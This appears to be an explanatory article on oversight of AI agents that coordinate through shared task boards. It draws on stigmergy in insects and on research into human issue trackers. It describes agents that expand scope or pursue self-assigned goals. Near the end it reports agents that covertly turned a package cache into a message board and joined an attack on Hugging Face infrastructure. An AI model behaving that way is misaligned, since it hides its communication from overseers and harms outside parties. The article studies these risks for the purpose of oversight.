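# Oversight of AI agents that coordinate through shared task queues and issue trackers

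## What does it mean for AI agents to coordinate through a shared task board?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out with tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and continues until it stops or someone stops it. When several agents work on one job, they can divide it using a task board, which is a shared, lasting record of tasks that every agent can read and write. The board can be an issue tracker (a website where a software team lists bugs to fix and features to build), a task queue from which programs take the next piece of work, or a text file that all the agents can open. An agent reads the board, picks a task, does it and records the outcome. It doesn't need to know which other agents exist. Coordination in which the trace one worker leaves prompts another worker's next action is called stigmergy, a term from the study of insects.

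A task is one item on the board. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a typical format from the company Corvic AI. Each task is a row in a table, with an identifier, a topic, a priority, a status (planned, waiting, in progress, done or failed), the agents assigned to it, every agent that has written to it, the time of the last change, and a free-text field. The software acts only on the short, exact fields and never interprets the free text, which holds whatever the next reader needs to know. People see the same table as cards arranged in columns, one for each status.

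A claim is an entry an agent makes to mark a task as its own, so that other agents don't work on it. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project. A reviewer examines the change before anyone merges it into the project.

### The life of a task

Suppose a librarian runs a website that lists readings and talks. She files task 41, which is to let visitors save an event to their phone's calendar. A planning agent reads it and files three smaller tasks. Task 42 is to generate the calendar file, task 43 is to put a button on the event page, and task 44 is to test the result on common phones. It notes that 43 and 44 cannot start until 42 is done.

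Worker A, an agent looking for open work, finds task 42 and writes its name against it. Any other worker that looks at the board now sees the claim and takes something else. Worker A writes the code, tries it on a real event and finds a defect. The website stores event times without a time zone, so a reading at six can land in a visitor's phone at five. Nobody asked about time zones, but the button is useless until someone repairs this. Worker A therefore files task 45, describes the fault in it, and sets its own task to waiting. Worker B claims task 45 and submits a pull request. At that moment the board looks like this:

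| Task | Work | Filed by | Claimed by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Let visitors save events to a phone calendar | Librarian | – | In progress |
| 42 | Generate the calendar file | Planner | Worker A | Waiting for 45 |
| 43 | Put a button on the event page | Planner | – | Planned |
| 44 | Test on common phones | Planner | – | Planned |
| 45 | Store event times with their time zone | Worker A | Worker B | In review |

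A reviewing agent reads the pull request and sees that it handles new events but leaves the existing ones wrong. It notes this in task 45 and moves the task back to "in progress". Worker B corrects the old events, the reviewer merges the change, and task 45 is done. Worker A can now finish task 42, which unblocks 43 and 44. When those are done, the librarian tries the button and closes task 41.

The planner, worker and reviewer roles follow a pattern from Hunt and colleagues, except that in their version only the planner assigns tasks, so that two workers never take the same one. They acknowledge that the software enforces none of this. The roles are written instructions to each agent, and any agent could move any task to any status. Other designs build some rules into the queue itself. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design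 in which the first claim on a task wins and an agent may hold only one unfinished claim at a time.

Of the five tasks in the table, a person filed one.

### Direct messages and fixed workflows

If the librarian's agents had sent each other messages instead, Worker A would have had to know which agent to tell about the time zones, and that agent would have had to exist already. Hunt and colleagues add that a message leaves no row showing who owes what, which matters once work runs for days and a person has to check it. The number of messages also grows quickly with the number of agents. If each of *n* agents reads every other agent's answer in every round, a round takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, or 90 for ten agents, and lasts until the slowest agent finishes.

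A common compromise is a main agent that hands out the pieces and collects the results. When Mao and colleagues timed this arrangement on a long coding task, the agents spent 44% of their combined time waiting. Four agents with a shared queue and a shared log of findings spent 2% of their time waiting. Mao and colleagues advocate the queue and picked this one task to illustrate their paper, so the result is better evidence of where the waiting comes from than of how much waiting a typical job involves.

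A fixed workflow removes the need to decide who tells whom. Somebody writes the steps in advance (generate the file, add the button, test, publish) and a program runs them in order. Anyone can read the whole plan before it starts and see how long it is, but its author has to know beforehand what the work will involve. No step in the librarian's workflow would have covered time zones, so the run would have halted or published a button that gives the wrong hour. With a board, the agents write the plan while they carry it out, so they can respond to what they find, but nobody can say at the start how many tasks there will be.

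A board also isn't the most efficient tool for every job. In a simulation by Hunt and colleagues, an agent had to wait for a long computation to end. A plain script that watched the computation and then called the agent used about 205 tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure language model usage) per task, while the board used about 920. Both figures stayed flat whether the wait was ten minutes or a day. In return for the extra tokens, the board provides a record that people and other agents can read, and it lets users describe in ordinary prose what an agent is waiting for.

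### Agents that start from nothing

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Long projects do not fit, so developers break them into separate runs. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, the AI company Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". If worker A's run ends overnight with task 42 half finished, the agent that picks it up in the morning has only the written record to go on. Anthropic has described an experiment in which one agent turned a product description into a task list and a second agent then built one feature at a time, leaving written material for the next session. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) presents a system that goes further and drops the agents' separate memories altogether, since everything they write to each other is on the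 shared record.

Agents can pass knowledge to each other through the text of tasks. On one working board, an agent posted a task to have a document typeset. The worker that took the task found out, among other things, which online archive supplied a missing component. The first agent included that information in a second task, and a different worker, with no memory of the first attempt, started from there.

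How well this works depends on the note. Hunt and colleagues had a small model simulate an agent that was moving database tables one at a time, stopped for an hours-long job, and later had to resume from a note it had written. To resume, it had to answer four questions, such as which table came next. When the instructions said only to write for a reader who could not see the conversation, the agent left a sufficient note in 20 of 20 runs with 10 tables, 15 of 20 with 50, and 1 of 20 with 200. Most of the failures at 200 tables occurred because the note omitted the number of tables already moved. When the instructions listed the four facts to record, all 20 runs succeeded at every size. The task was artificial and the facts were short, so writing a sufficient note is probably harder in real work. An agent that starts with only the note cannot recover what it omits and has little reason to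 doubt its errors.

### Where the idea comes from

The arrangement is much older than language models. The idea of one record that both stores the state of the work and triggers the next step comes from Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed between 1971 and 1976, which *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* names as the first "blackboard system". Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980) explain in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that its modules each had one speciality, such as syllables, words or grammar, and never called one another. Instead, a module wrote a guess on a shared blackboard, which triggered any modules that could build on it. A new syllable, for example, triggered the module that proposed words, which typically produced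 about 50 candidates at each syllable position. Guesses led to more guesses, creating more work than the system could do, and Erman and colleagues call this explosion of activity the major obstacle to finding the best interpretation. To deal with it, they added a scheduler, which scored every waiting action by its likely value to the whole and ran the highest first, and a module that decided when to halt.

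*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for computers to decide which of them should do which task. A computer with work to give away announces it, idle computers bid, and the announcer awards a contract and becomes its manager. A contractor may split its task and contract out the parts, becoming a manager in turn. A manager that ends a contract also ends every outstanding subcontract beneath it. Smith's computers exchanged messages and shared no memory, so this was not a shared board. The protocol's contribution is a chain of responsibility, with a way to stop a whole branch of work at once. *Generative Communication in Linda* (Gelernter, 1985) introduced a programming language with a forerunner of the way agents claim tasks from a board. Linda programs place items of data, called tuples, in a shared "tuple space", where other programs can read or withdraw them. If two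 programs try to withdraw the same tuple, exactly one gets it. A tuple stays until a program withdraws it, so the sender may finish before the receiver starts. *Linda in Context* (Carriero and Gelernter, 1989) pointed out that a program could use such a space to communicate with a future version of itself, much as an agent does when it leaves a note for its next run.

### Loops, scope creep and self-assigned goals

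Task 45 was a good task because it recorded a real obstacle an agent had found. The same freedom to add tasks also allows three kinds of problems.

A task loop is a pattern in which work on tasks keeps producing more tasks, or repeated work, without progress towards the original request. Suppose the library's newsletter program expects times in the old format, so it prints the wrong hours after worker B repairs the time zones. Another agent files task 46 about the wrong hours and fixes them the quickest way, by restoring the old format. That makes the calendar file wrong again, so worker A files task 47, which repeats task 45 in different words. Each task is completed competently and marked "done", but the librarian still has no button. An endless series of new tasks would also be a loop if none of them helped to deliver the button.

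Scope creep is the growth of a task beyond what its requester asked for. Worker B might repair the event times, then rewrite the dates in the room-booking pages, and finally replace the booking software. Each step follows sensibly from the one before. Unlike work stuck in a loop, this work may well finish, but the librarian gets her button along with a booking system she never mentioned and now has to check. Task 45 is not scope creep, because the button cannot work without it. Other cases are less clear, and people could disagree about whether the request covers correcting the times of last year's events.

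A self-assigned goal is an aim that an agent pursues although no person set it and it does not follow from one a person set. For example, an agent might read the attendance figures and start filing tasks for reminder emails and for a list of visitors who might come more often. Higher attendance is neither part of the button nor a means to it. But if the librarian had earlier given the agents a standing objective, a lasting instruction such as "raise attendance" from which they derive their own tasks, the same tasks would serve her aim, even though she chose none of them. Recognizing a self-assigned goal therefore requires knowing where a task came from, because the wording can be the same in both cases.

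These all need different remedies, even though they look alike on a busy board because each makes the list longer. A rule that blocks duplicate tasks might catch task 47, but it would allow a single enormous rewrite of the booking system and wouldn't affect a campaign of reminder emails.

### Oversight

Oversight here means the ability to see, approve, redirect and stop work. For the librarian, seeing means finding out which tasks exist and why. Approving means that a step, such as the change to every stored event time, cannot go ahead until she agrees. A board makes this kind of approval fairly easy. In the system of Hunt and colleagues, an agent can post a task addressed to a person and end its turn, and the person's answer starts it again, so the agent doesn't have to keep running however long the answer takes. Redirecting means changing a task's text or priority, or sending it back. Stopping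 work is hard without a record of which tasks grew out of which. Contract Net had these links built in, but if the librarian closes task 41 on a plain list, tasks 45 and 46 stay open, and agents will keep claiming them unless someone has recorded that they grew out of 41.

Watching each agent closely can miss faults in how the agents interact. In the time-zone loop, worker B's record shows a correct repair, and so does the record of the agent that fixed the newsletter. The fault lies in the sequence of repairs, which neither record contains. Hunt and colleagues describe a less visible case, in which two agents each wait for a task that the other intends to post. Each is waiting as it should, but the software cannot detect the circle because the agents state in prose what they are waiting for. A person looking at the board might notice it.

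The same kind of problem can go unnoticed in finished work. In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) had up to five agents write parts of one small program in a shared document. The edits always merged without a technical failure, but a manual review of 60 of the 600 runs found parts that contradicted each other, such as two agents declaring the same thing. Pugachev puts the rate at roughly 5 to 10%, but this estimate is loose because the same passage also gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones.

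A supervisor who reads only the board can also be misled. Hunt and colleagues examined 16 delegated tasks on one board. Three had ended in errors but were listed as "done", because the software set that status whenever a worker stopped for any reason. The errors were recorded only in the files the workers left behind.

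## What does the theory of stigmergy predict about runaway work?

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild their nests. An insect colony looks well organized, yet each insect seems to go about its own business. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes two earlier explanations. Some biologists thought of the colony as a single organism with laws of its own. Others, such as Étienne Rabaud, believed that each insect behaves as if it were alone and that the collective work is just the sum of individual efforts. Grassé found the link between insect and colony in the nest itself. He wrote that the worker "does not direct his work, but is guided by it" (translated in Holland and Melhuish, *Introduction to stigmergy*). A termite adds soil where the existing structure prompts it to, and the changed structure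 then prompts the next action by the same termite or any other.

Heylighen's *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II* (2016) defines stigmergy by a trace and the action it prompts, without mentioning insects, so the definition covers Wikipedia edits as well as ant trails. A task board fits too, since worker A's filing of task 45 led worker B to start work on the time zones. Holland and Melhuish add that a trace must last long enough to affect what somebody does later, but neither account requires the work to be useful or to end.

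A 1978 experiment by A. P. Smith, retold by Theraulaz and Bonabeau, shows how stigmergy can produce needless work. The wasp *Paralastor* builds a mud funnel over its nest hole in five stages, and the end of each stage is the cue for the next. After the fifth stage no cue remains, so the wasp stops. Smith made a hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The hole resembled the one that normally prompts the wasp to start a funnel. The wasp examined the damage several times and then built a second funnel on top of the first.

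The library's time-zone loop has the same structure, because the newsletter fix restores the cue for task 45 and worker A responds as it did before. Both the wasp and worker A respond correctly to the cue they encounter.

### Kinds of trace

Grassé's definition of stigmergy covered traces that are part of the work itself, such as the pellet of soil a termite adds to its nest. Holland and Melhuish note that biologists later extended it to any change an animal makes to its surroundings. The broader definition includes markers left as signals, such as the pheromone on an ant trail, which only affects other ants.

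On a software project, the code is the work and the tasks are markers. An agent that finds a half-finished function and completes it is responding to the work. Markers are easy to make and can be wrong about the work. For example, task 43 could stay open after somebody has added the button, and an agent might then add another. But code alone is a poor guide to what comes next. Bolici, Howison and Crowston point out in *The under-appreciated role of stigmergic coordination in software development* that code shows what programmers have finished but not necessarily what they plan.

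Theraulaz and Bonabeau draw a separate distinction, between cues that vary in strength and cues that differ in kind. More pheromone on a trail makes an ant likelier to do the same thing, namely follow it. A completed funnel stem and a completed bell make the wasp do different things. Boards and code contain both:

| | Varies in strength | Differs in kind |
|---|---|---|
| The work itself | Number of failing tests in one part of the program | A missing function or a broken page |
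| A marker | Priority, or number of duplicate reports | Status: "planned" calls for a worker, "in review" for a reviewer |

A sequence of different kinds of cues can end, as the funnel's does, but it doesn't have to. The paper wasp *Polistes* builds a flat comb of six-sided cells. Theraulaz and Bonabeau show a comb of six cells with 12 places where a wasp could add a seventh, and the number of places rises as the comb grows. In their simulation, artificial wasps followed two rules, one for adding a cell where two walls already exist and one for adding a cell where three exist. Any comb of two or more cells has at least one such place, so wasps following only these rules would never run out of work. Real nests reach about 150 cells, so something other than the two rules must stop the wasps.

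The simulation also shows the effect of priorities. Artificial wasps that built at every suitable place they met produced a comb with lobes and gaps. With the building probabilities measured in real colonies (0.55 for a three-wall place and 0.057 for a two-wall place), they mostly finished one row before starting another, and the comb came out round. Agents that prefer tasks completing something already begun should likewise leave less work half-finished on a task board, although this preference does not make the work end.

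Holland and Melhuish describe another effect, in which a trace changes the result of an action without changing anyone's decision. A driver on a muddy track steers one way, but the ruts take the car another way, and the car deepens the ruts. Existing code can affect an agent's work in the same way. If earlier agents made every page of the library's website depend on one date function, a worker that intends only a small repair to that function will change the whole site.

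### Positive feedback on the double bridge

The best-known measurements of cues that vary in strength come from ants. In experiments that Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues published in 1990, a colony of Argentine ants could reach food over a bridge with two branches. Nearly the whole colony eventually used the same branch, even when both were the same length. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues explain why in a 1997 review. Ants lay pheromone as they walk and tend to follow it. The first ants choose at random, but sooner or later a few more happen to take one branch than the other. That branch then carries more pheromone, so it attracts more ants, which lay more pheromone.

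Deneubourg's group described the choice with a formula. If *A* ants have already taken branch A and *B* ants have taken branch B, the probability that the next ant takes branch A is

$$P(A) = \frac{(k+A)^n}{(k+A)^n + (k+B)^n}$$

Le Goff and Soulier (2014), in *Parameter estimation of a two-colored urn model class*, write the same formula with different letters. They describe *k* as the attractiveness of an unmarked branch and *n* as the ants' sensitivity to differences in pheromone. If *k* is large, the first few ants make little difference. The usual values for Argentine ants are *n* = 2 and *k* = 20, so after 10 ants have taken branch A and none has taken B, the next ant takes A with probability 30² / (30² + 20²) = 900/1300, or about 0.69. For black garden ants, *How many more is different?* (2025) uses *n* = 2 and *k* = 6, and the same lead of 10 gives 0.88.

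The table applies the formula with *k* = 20 and three values of *n*.

| Ants so far on A | Ants so far on B | P(A) if n = 0.5 | P(A) if n = 1 | P(A) if n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

In the last row, branch A has had two thirds of the traffic. With *n* = 2, the next ant takes branch A with probability 0.77, so its share tends to grow. With *n* = 1, the probability is close to its current share, and with *n* = 0.5, the lead shrinks. Le Goff and Soulier's general result is that one branch eventually wins when *n* and *k* are both above 1, and the traffic evens out when *n* is below 1.

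The formula describes where ants go, assuming that they keep coming. By itself, it predicts that they will concentrate in one place, but it does not predict whether the total amount of work will grow. On a board, the equivalent would be agents crowding into one part of a project because earlier agents left many tasks and notes there. For example, a dozen open tasks about the room-booking pages might lead the next agent to inspect those pages and find another problem to fix. This is a conjecture about agents, and testing it would require measuring how much each earlier task in an area raises the chance of another.

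The bridge experiments also show how a poor choice can last. If one branch is shorter, the colony usually picks it, because the first ants to return have marked it in both directions while others are still on the long one. But Bonabeau and colleagues report that Argentine ants do not switch to a short branch added later, since the old trail is already too strong. Black garden ants can switch, because an ant heading almost at right angles to its destination often turns back. Having information about the goal that doesn't come from the trail is enough to correct the colony's mistake.

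Deneubourg's group fitted *n* to the behavior of whole colonies, so it doesn't describe an individual ant. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, followed single ants across an empty arena and found that they turned in proportion to the difference in pheromone between left and right, divided by the total. That corresponds to *n* = 1, at which no branch should take over. Yet simulated ants with this mild response, plus some random error in direction, still formed trails. The steep response appeared only at the level of the group. A developer who tests one agent and finds that it reacts moderately to the board's contents therefore can't conclude that twenty agents will react moderately as a group.

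### Evaporation and other limits

Le Goff and Soulier list the assumptions behind the formula, one of which is that the trail does not evaporate during the experiment. Over longer periods it does, and *How many more is different?* describes a version that includes the loss. If *C* is the amount of pheromone on branch A, then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = q\,\varphi\,P(A) - v\,C$$

where *φ* is the rate at which ants leave the nest, *q* is the amount of pheromone each one lays, *v* is the fraction that evaporates per unit of time, and *P(A)* now depends on the pheromone on each branch instead of the count of ants. Branch B has an equation of the same form. Adding the two shows that the total settles at *qφ/v*, so evaporation puts a ceiling on how much trail can exist.

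It also sets a threshold. Suppose both branches hold the same amount *C* and branch A then gains a small surplus. The surplus attracts extra deposits at a relative rate of *nC*/(*k* + *C*), while evaporation removes it at a relative rate of 1, so it grows only if *nC* is greater than *k* + *C*. With *n* = 2, each branch must hold more than *k* units. Below that level, chance leads fade and the ants keep using both branches. Faster evaporation lowers *C*, so a colony needs more traffic before one trail can take over.

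Observations agree with this. According to *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour*, an ant colony goes from random choices to a single trail as the flow of ants rises. Termites show a similar threshold. Theraulaz and Bonabeau explain that when there are too few builders, the pheromone in a pile of soil disappears before the next termite arrives, so no pillar forms.

If nothing evaporates, *v* is zero, and the ceiling and the threshold both disappear. Any group with *n* above 1 will then lock onto one branch, however slowly the ants arrive. An ordinary task board is closer to this case, because an open task from last year looks much the same as one from this morning.

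But evaporation does not remove a trail that ants keep renewing, as the circular ant mill shows. Army ants, many of them nearly blind, follow the trail laid by the ants ahead. If a group loses the main column and its trail curves back on itself, the ants walk in a circle. Each lap renews the pheromone, so the trail never fades, and the ants may continue until many die of exhaustion. Each ant follows a rule that normally leads it home, and none can detect from where it stands that the path is closed. The time-zone loop is similar, with two agents each repairing what the other just changed. Some boards remove tasks that nobody has touched for a month, but this would not end such a loop because its tasks are always recent.

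Insects have other limits that don't depend on fading. *Analytical and Numerical Investigation of Ant Behavior Under Crowded Conditions* (2008) describes a version of the bridge experiment with narrow branches. When the branches were wide, most ants used the same one. When they were narrow, ants going in opposite directions collided, and about 60% of those pushed back at a fork took the other branch, so the colony used both. A claim on a task board has much the same effect, because it sends a second agent to other tasks. This spreads the agents out but doesn't reduce the number of tasks they create.

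Another limit comes from the termite queen. Bonabeau and colleagues describe how workers build a chamber around her. Her scent weakens with distance, and workers add soil only where its strength falls within a certain range. Elsewhere they leave the soil alone or even tear down existing walls. The wall therefore follows the outline of her body at a roughly constant distance. The workers are guided by a signal that their own building does not produce. On a task board, the original request could limit work in the same way, provided that agents check each new task against the request itself and not only against the task that prompted it.

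### When the work limits itself and when it runs away

The insect cases suggest that work can run away in two ways. It can spread, as the comb does, because each completed piece opens more places to build. It can also circle, as the ants in a mill do, because a series of actions restores the cue that started it. The number of open tasks doesn't have to grow when work circles, so a board can look stable while its agents get nothing done.

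| What can stop the work | In insects | On a board |
|---|---|---|
| The work uses up its cue | A finished funnel prompts no more building | A closed task attracts no worker, unless the work created further tasks |
| Traces fade | An unused trail evaporates | Usually absent |
| Workers get in each other's way | Collisions push ants to the other branch | Claims turn away a second worker |
| A reference outside the work | The queen's scent sets the position of the wall | The original request, if agents consult it |
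| The supply of workers runs out | A colony has a finite number of foragers | The budget for running agents |

On most boards, the main limit on runaway work is that finishing a task removes the cue that prompted it. This works well when tasks are self-contained, but fails when each finished task creates more than one new task on average. How fast the list then grows depends on the supply of workers. An ant colony can't produce a thousand extra foragers in a minute, but a program can keep starting agents for as long as somebody pays for them.

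Bonabeau and colleagues stress that self-organized systems are not necessarily adaptive or even cooperative, so the orderliness of ant colonies is not evidence that stigmergy tends to regulate itself. Natural selection acted on details such as how quickly a pheromone evaporates and how strongly an insect responds to it, and kept the combinations that worked. A new task board has not gone through that selection, so if its agents add tasks at a sustainable rate, either someone designed it that way or it happened by chance.

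### How far the analogy holds

Unlike termites, which react to a cue, language-model agents read what a cue means and can reject it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store of named values. The instructions described the store to each agent as its own scratch space and never mentioned the other agents. Two of the agents each had half of the information needed for a joint answer. Both got it right in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. When each agent had a private store, no pair succeeded in either version.

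In one of these runs, two agents with unrelated tasks saved their results under the same name, so the second result replaced the first. When the first agent came back, it read 77, noted that this was wrong and submitted its own correct answer, 52. An insect following a trail has no comparable way to notice an error, but this agent could because it had already worked out the answer. In the same run, the two agents with the joint task each took the other's number from the store and had no way to check it. An agent that picks up a task from a board is more often in that position, since it seldom knows enough to judge whether the task was worth filing.

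The experiment also casts doubt on applying the ants' formula to AI agents. Researchers can fit *n* and *k* to a species in a given setup because its response is fairly regular. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting" from the instructions, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went from reading each other's entries in 50 of 50 runs to doing so in 1 of 50. The agents had stopped checking the store a second time. If a routine instruction can change the response this much, values of *n* and *k* measured on one board may not apply to another with slightly different prompts, or to the same board after an update.

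Insects also have a fixed repertoire. Theraulaz and Bonabeau could imitate the nests of several wasp species with between 12 and 39 rules, each linking one arrangement of bricks to one action. Agents can write kinds of tasks that nobody foresaw, so a developer cannot list every cue in advance and check where it leads. Agents can even find a new medium. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 in environments it meant to keep separate. The agents turned part of a shared cache of software packages into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A supervisor watching only the official board would have missed both the messages and the attack.

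The theory is least useful where agents have goals. A termite needs no idea of a nest to build one, and everything above explains how work can multiply or repeat without anybody wanting it to. An agent, however, may keep the same aim from one task to the next. That could make it safer, much as a sense of direction lets a black garden ant abandon a bad trail. An agent that remembers the librarian wanted a calendar button can decline to rewrite the booking system. But an aim could also lead an agent to file tasks that no trace on the board prompted, such as the reminder emails meant to raise attendance. Stigmergy can explain how other agents pick up those tasks and carry them out, but not the aim behind them.

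## What does research on human teams say about issue trackers?

Software teams have worked from shared boards for decades, and researchers can ask team members why they acted as they did. Most of this research belongs to computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how people work together through computers. Much of it concerns what people do in connection with the tracker but don't record there.

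### Articulation work

When several people share a job, they spend some of their effort fitting the pieces together, which sociologists call articulation work. On the library's website, writing the code that generates a calendar file is ordinary work. Deciding who repairs the time zones and noting that the button has to wait for the file are articulation work, which isn't visible in the finished button.

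In 1996, the CSCW researchers Kjeld Schmidt and Carla Simone described how groups reduce the effort of articulation work by using what they called a coordination mechanism. It combines a protocol (an agreed procedure for who does what, and when) with an artifact that carries it, such as a form. *Stigmergic coordination in FLOSS development teams* (Bolici, Howison and Crowston, 2015) quotes Schmidt's later wording, in which the artifact "stipulates and mediates" the articulation of the work. On a typical tracker, a developer who has fixed a bug sets its status to "resolved". The team has agreed that a resolved bug goes back to whoever reported it, who either closes or reopens it, so the developer doesn't have to find that person and ask for a check. If the people who report bugs stopped following the agreement, developers could still change the status, but nobody would act on it.

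Filing a task is articulation work, the work of coordinating other work, so a board with many new tasks may reflect a lot of coordinating and very little building. The time-zone loop was a failure of articulation work, since no agent had worked out that the newsletter depended on the old format.

### Coordination through the code

Schmidt and Simone treated articulation as something people do alongside the work. Kevin Crowston and his colleagues have asked whether developers need that separate activity, or whether they can coordinate by reading each other's code, as termites respond to the nest. They studied open-source projects, whose code is public and whose contributors are often volunteers who seldom meet. *Coordination of Free/Libre Open Source Software development* (Crowston, Wei and colleagues, 2005) analyzed how such projects coordinate. The later test of whether developers coordinate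 through code used Fire and Gaim, two instant messaging programs.

Bolici and colleagues reasoned that if developers coordinate through code, some jobs that several of them worked on should show no trace of discussion. They examined 20 tasks in which more than one developer wrote code, and for 14 of them they found no discussion between the developers in the public archives. In one task on the Fire project, two developers changed the code for transferring files 31 times in 25 days without an archived message. In another case, a user posted a fix for two bugs without discussing them first, and a few days later a second user posted a better fix. The lead developer thanked him in one short sentence and closed the report.

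The study by Bolici and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks. The developers also used private chat but could not supply the logs, and Bolici and colleagues acknowledge that the missing discussions may have taken place there. Some of their examples also involve written notes as well as code. In one, a developer building a feature to block unwanted contacts wrote in the note attached to his change that one piece was still missing, and a colleague supplied it four hours later. The study does show that people who know a program well can coordinate much of their work through code and very short notes, but it can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of the notes.

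To settle the matter, Bolici and colleagues suggested interviewing programmers about how they had coordinated a particular task, with a record of their clicks to help them remember. A similar study of agents would be much easier, because a developer can log every file an agent opens before it changes anything.

Open-source developers may also need less coordination than one would expect. In a presentation on the projects Fire and Gaim, Howison reported that 30 of 106 tasks consisted of a single contribution of code. Most work was short and done by one person, and each piece built on the last. Developers often put off complex work until other changes had made it easier, and sometimes that never happened. An agent told to clear every task from the board probably won't leave a hard one alone for a year, as a volunteer can.

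Reading other people's work also takes skill. Howison, Østerlund and colleagues (2012), in *Stigmergy and Implicit Coordination in Software Development*, point out that a novice and an expert may draw very different conclusions from the same code. Open-source developers commonly advise contributors not to "go dark" (work out of sight for a long time) or drop a "codebomb" (a change so large that others struggle to interpret it), and Howison and colleagues see this advice as a way to keep work readable. *Work Features to Support Stigmergic Coordination in Distributed Teams* develops this into a theory that work can coordinate a team if it is of a recognizable kind and others can see it, move it around and combine it with their own. The theory still needs an empirical test.

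### Disagreements inside the tracker

For *The Social Nature of Issue Tracking in Software Engineering*, Bertram (2009) interviewed 15 people in four organizations about small software teams whose members sat in the same room. The teams relied on the tracker as a basic channel of communication even though they talked face to face all the time. Customers, project managers, testers and programmers all contributed to it. Bertram describes its entries as boundary objects, a term from computer-supported cooperative work for things that several groups use together but understand differently.

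Bertram found that people's views differed on six matters: whether the tracker was a list of bugs, a list of tasks or a to-do list; when a suspected problem counted as a bug; how many fields a report should have; what its priority was; who owned it; and who should be able to read it. With fifteen participants, the study can show that such differences exist, but not how common they are.

Suppose a librarian files an issue about a wrong event time and marks it "urgent" because visitors are arriving an hour late. A programmer who reserves "urgent" for crashes lowers the priority to "normal", the librarian objects, and they settle it in the comments. On such a team, a priority label is one person's position in a discussion that may not be over, but an agent that picks its next task by priority treats the label as settled.

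Requests can change meaning as they pass through a team. Lee and Ko (2012), in *Representations of user feedback in an agile, collocated software team*, observed one team for six months and followed users' requests through its process. They compare the result to a game of telephone. By the end, it can be hard to make sure that the team fixed the problem the user reported.

### What bug records leave out

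In *The Secret Life of Bugs* (2009), Aranda and Venolia tested how far bug records at Microsoft could be trusted by comparing them with what had actually happened. They studied ten recently closed bugs, nine chosen at random and one that had come through customer support. For each bug, they contacted the people named in the record, followed up the other people and documents those people mentioned, and worked back to the start of the story, interviewing 26 people in all. They then sent a survey to 1,500 employees about the last bug each had helped to resolve, and received 110 replies.

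The records were wrong or misleading in seven of the ten cases and incomplete in all ten. Aranda and Venolia kept a separate history of each bug for each level of effort. Adding up their counts for the ten bugs gives these totals:

| Method of reconstructing the history | Events found |
|---|---|
| Automatic reading of the bug record | 103 |
| The same, plus an automatic search of email and other databases | 315 |
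| The same, plus a person who reads all of it and makes the connections | 519 |
| The same, plus interviews | 617 |

The tracker's record alone yields about a sixth of the events. Three complicated bugs account for most of the gap, and some events were trivial, so the proportion matters less than where the other events were found. Most of them existed in electronic form but were not linked to the record. In 2009 only a person could make those connections. A language model can now do much of that work, so an agent with access to a team's email might recover much of what the tracker lacks.

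The reasons for people's actions were harder to recover. One tester had filed a bug although she suspected a false alarm, and another record showed no activity for weeks after a burst of frantic email. In both cases, Aranda and Venolia learned the reason only by asking the people involved.

In the survey, the person listed as a bug's owner had driven its resolution in only 34% of cases, and in 11% had nothing to do with it. Respondents judged the account of the fix incomplete, inaccurate or missing in 35% of cases, and the account of the cause in 26%. Where the fix involved changing code, 23% of the records had no link to the change. These percentages are rough, because the survey covered a single company and had a 7% response rate, but the interviews revealed the same faults. In one case, a developer wrote a fix without knowing that a tester had already filed the bug. In two others, the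 record stayed open long after the repair because somebody forgot to close it.

Aranda and Venolia also list "follow-up bugs", which people file while fixing something else, as worker A did with task 45. In one of the ten cases, the bug's record had no link to another bug found during its repair. They judged Microsoft's records to be at least as thorough as those of comparable companies, yet a reader could not always trace a task to the one that had produced it.

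### Bug tossing

A tracker also makes it easy to hand a task to someone else. Researchers call this bug tossing, and it is the closest thing in human teams to a task loop. Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann (2009), in *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs*, analyzed 445,000 reports from two open-source projects, the programming tool Eclipse and the browser project Mozilla. Among reports with an assigned developer and a verified resolution, 44% in Eclipse and 37% in Mozilla had moved to another developer at least once. About 16% of the Eclipse reports and 15% of the Mozilla reports had three or more assignees, and only about one in a thousand had ten or more. Each toss took 50 days on average.

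Some of these tosses may have had nothing to do with the bug. When the researchers showed their charts to the Eclipse developers, Oberhuber (2009), in *Bug Tossing Graphs*, replied that several people on the charts had retired. Many tosses might have come from one person giving up all their open bugs on the same day.

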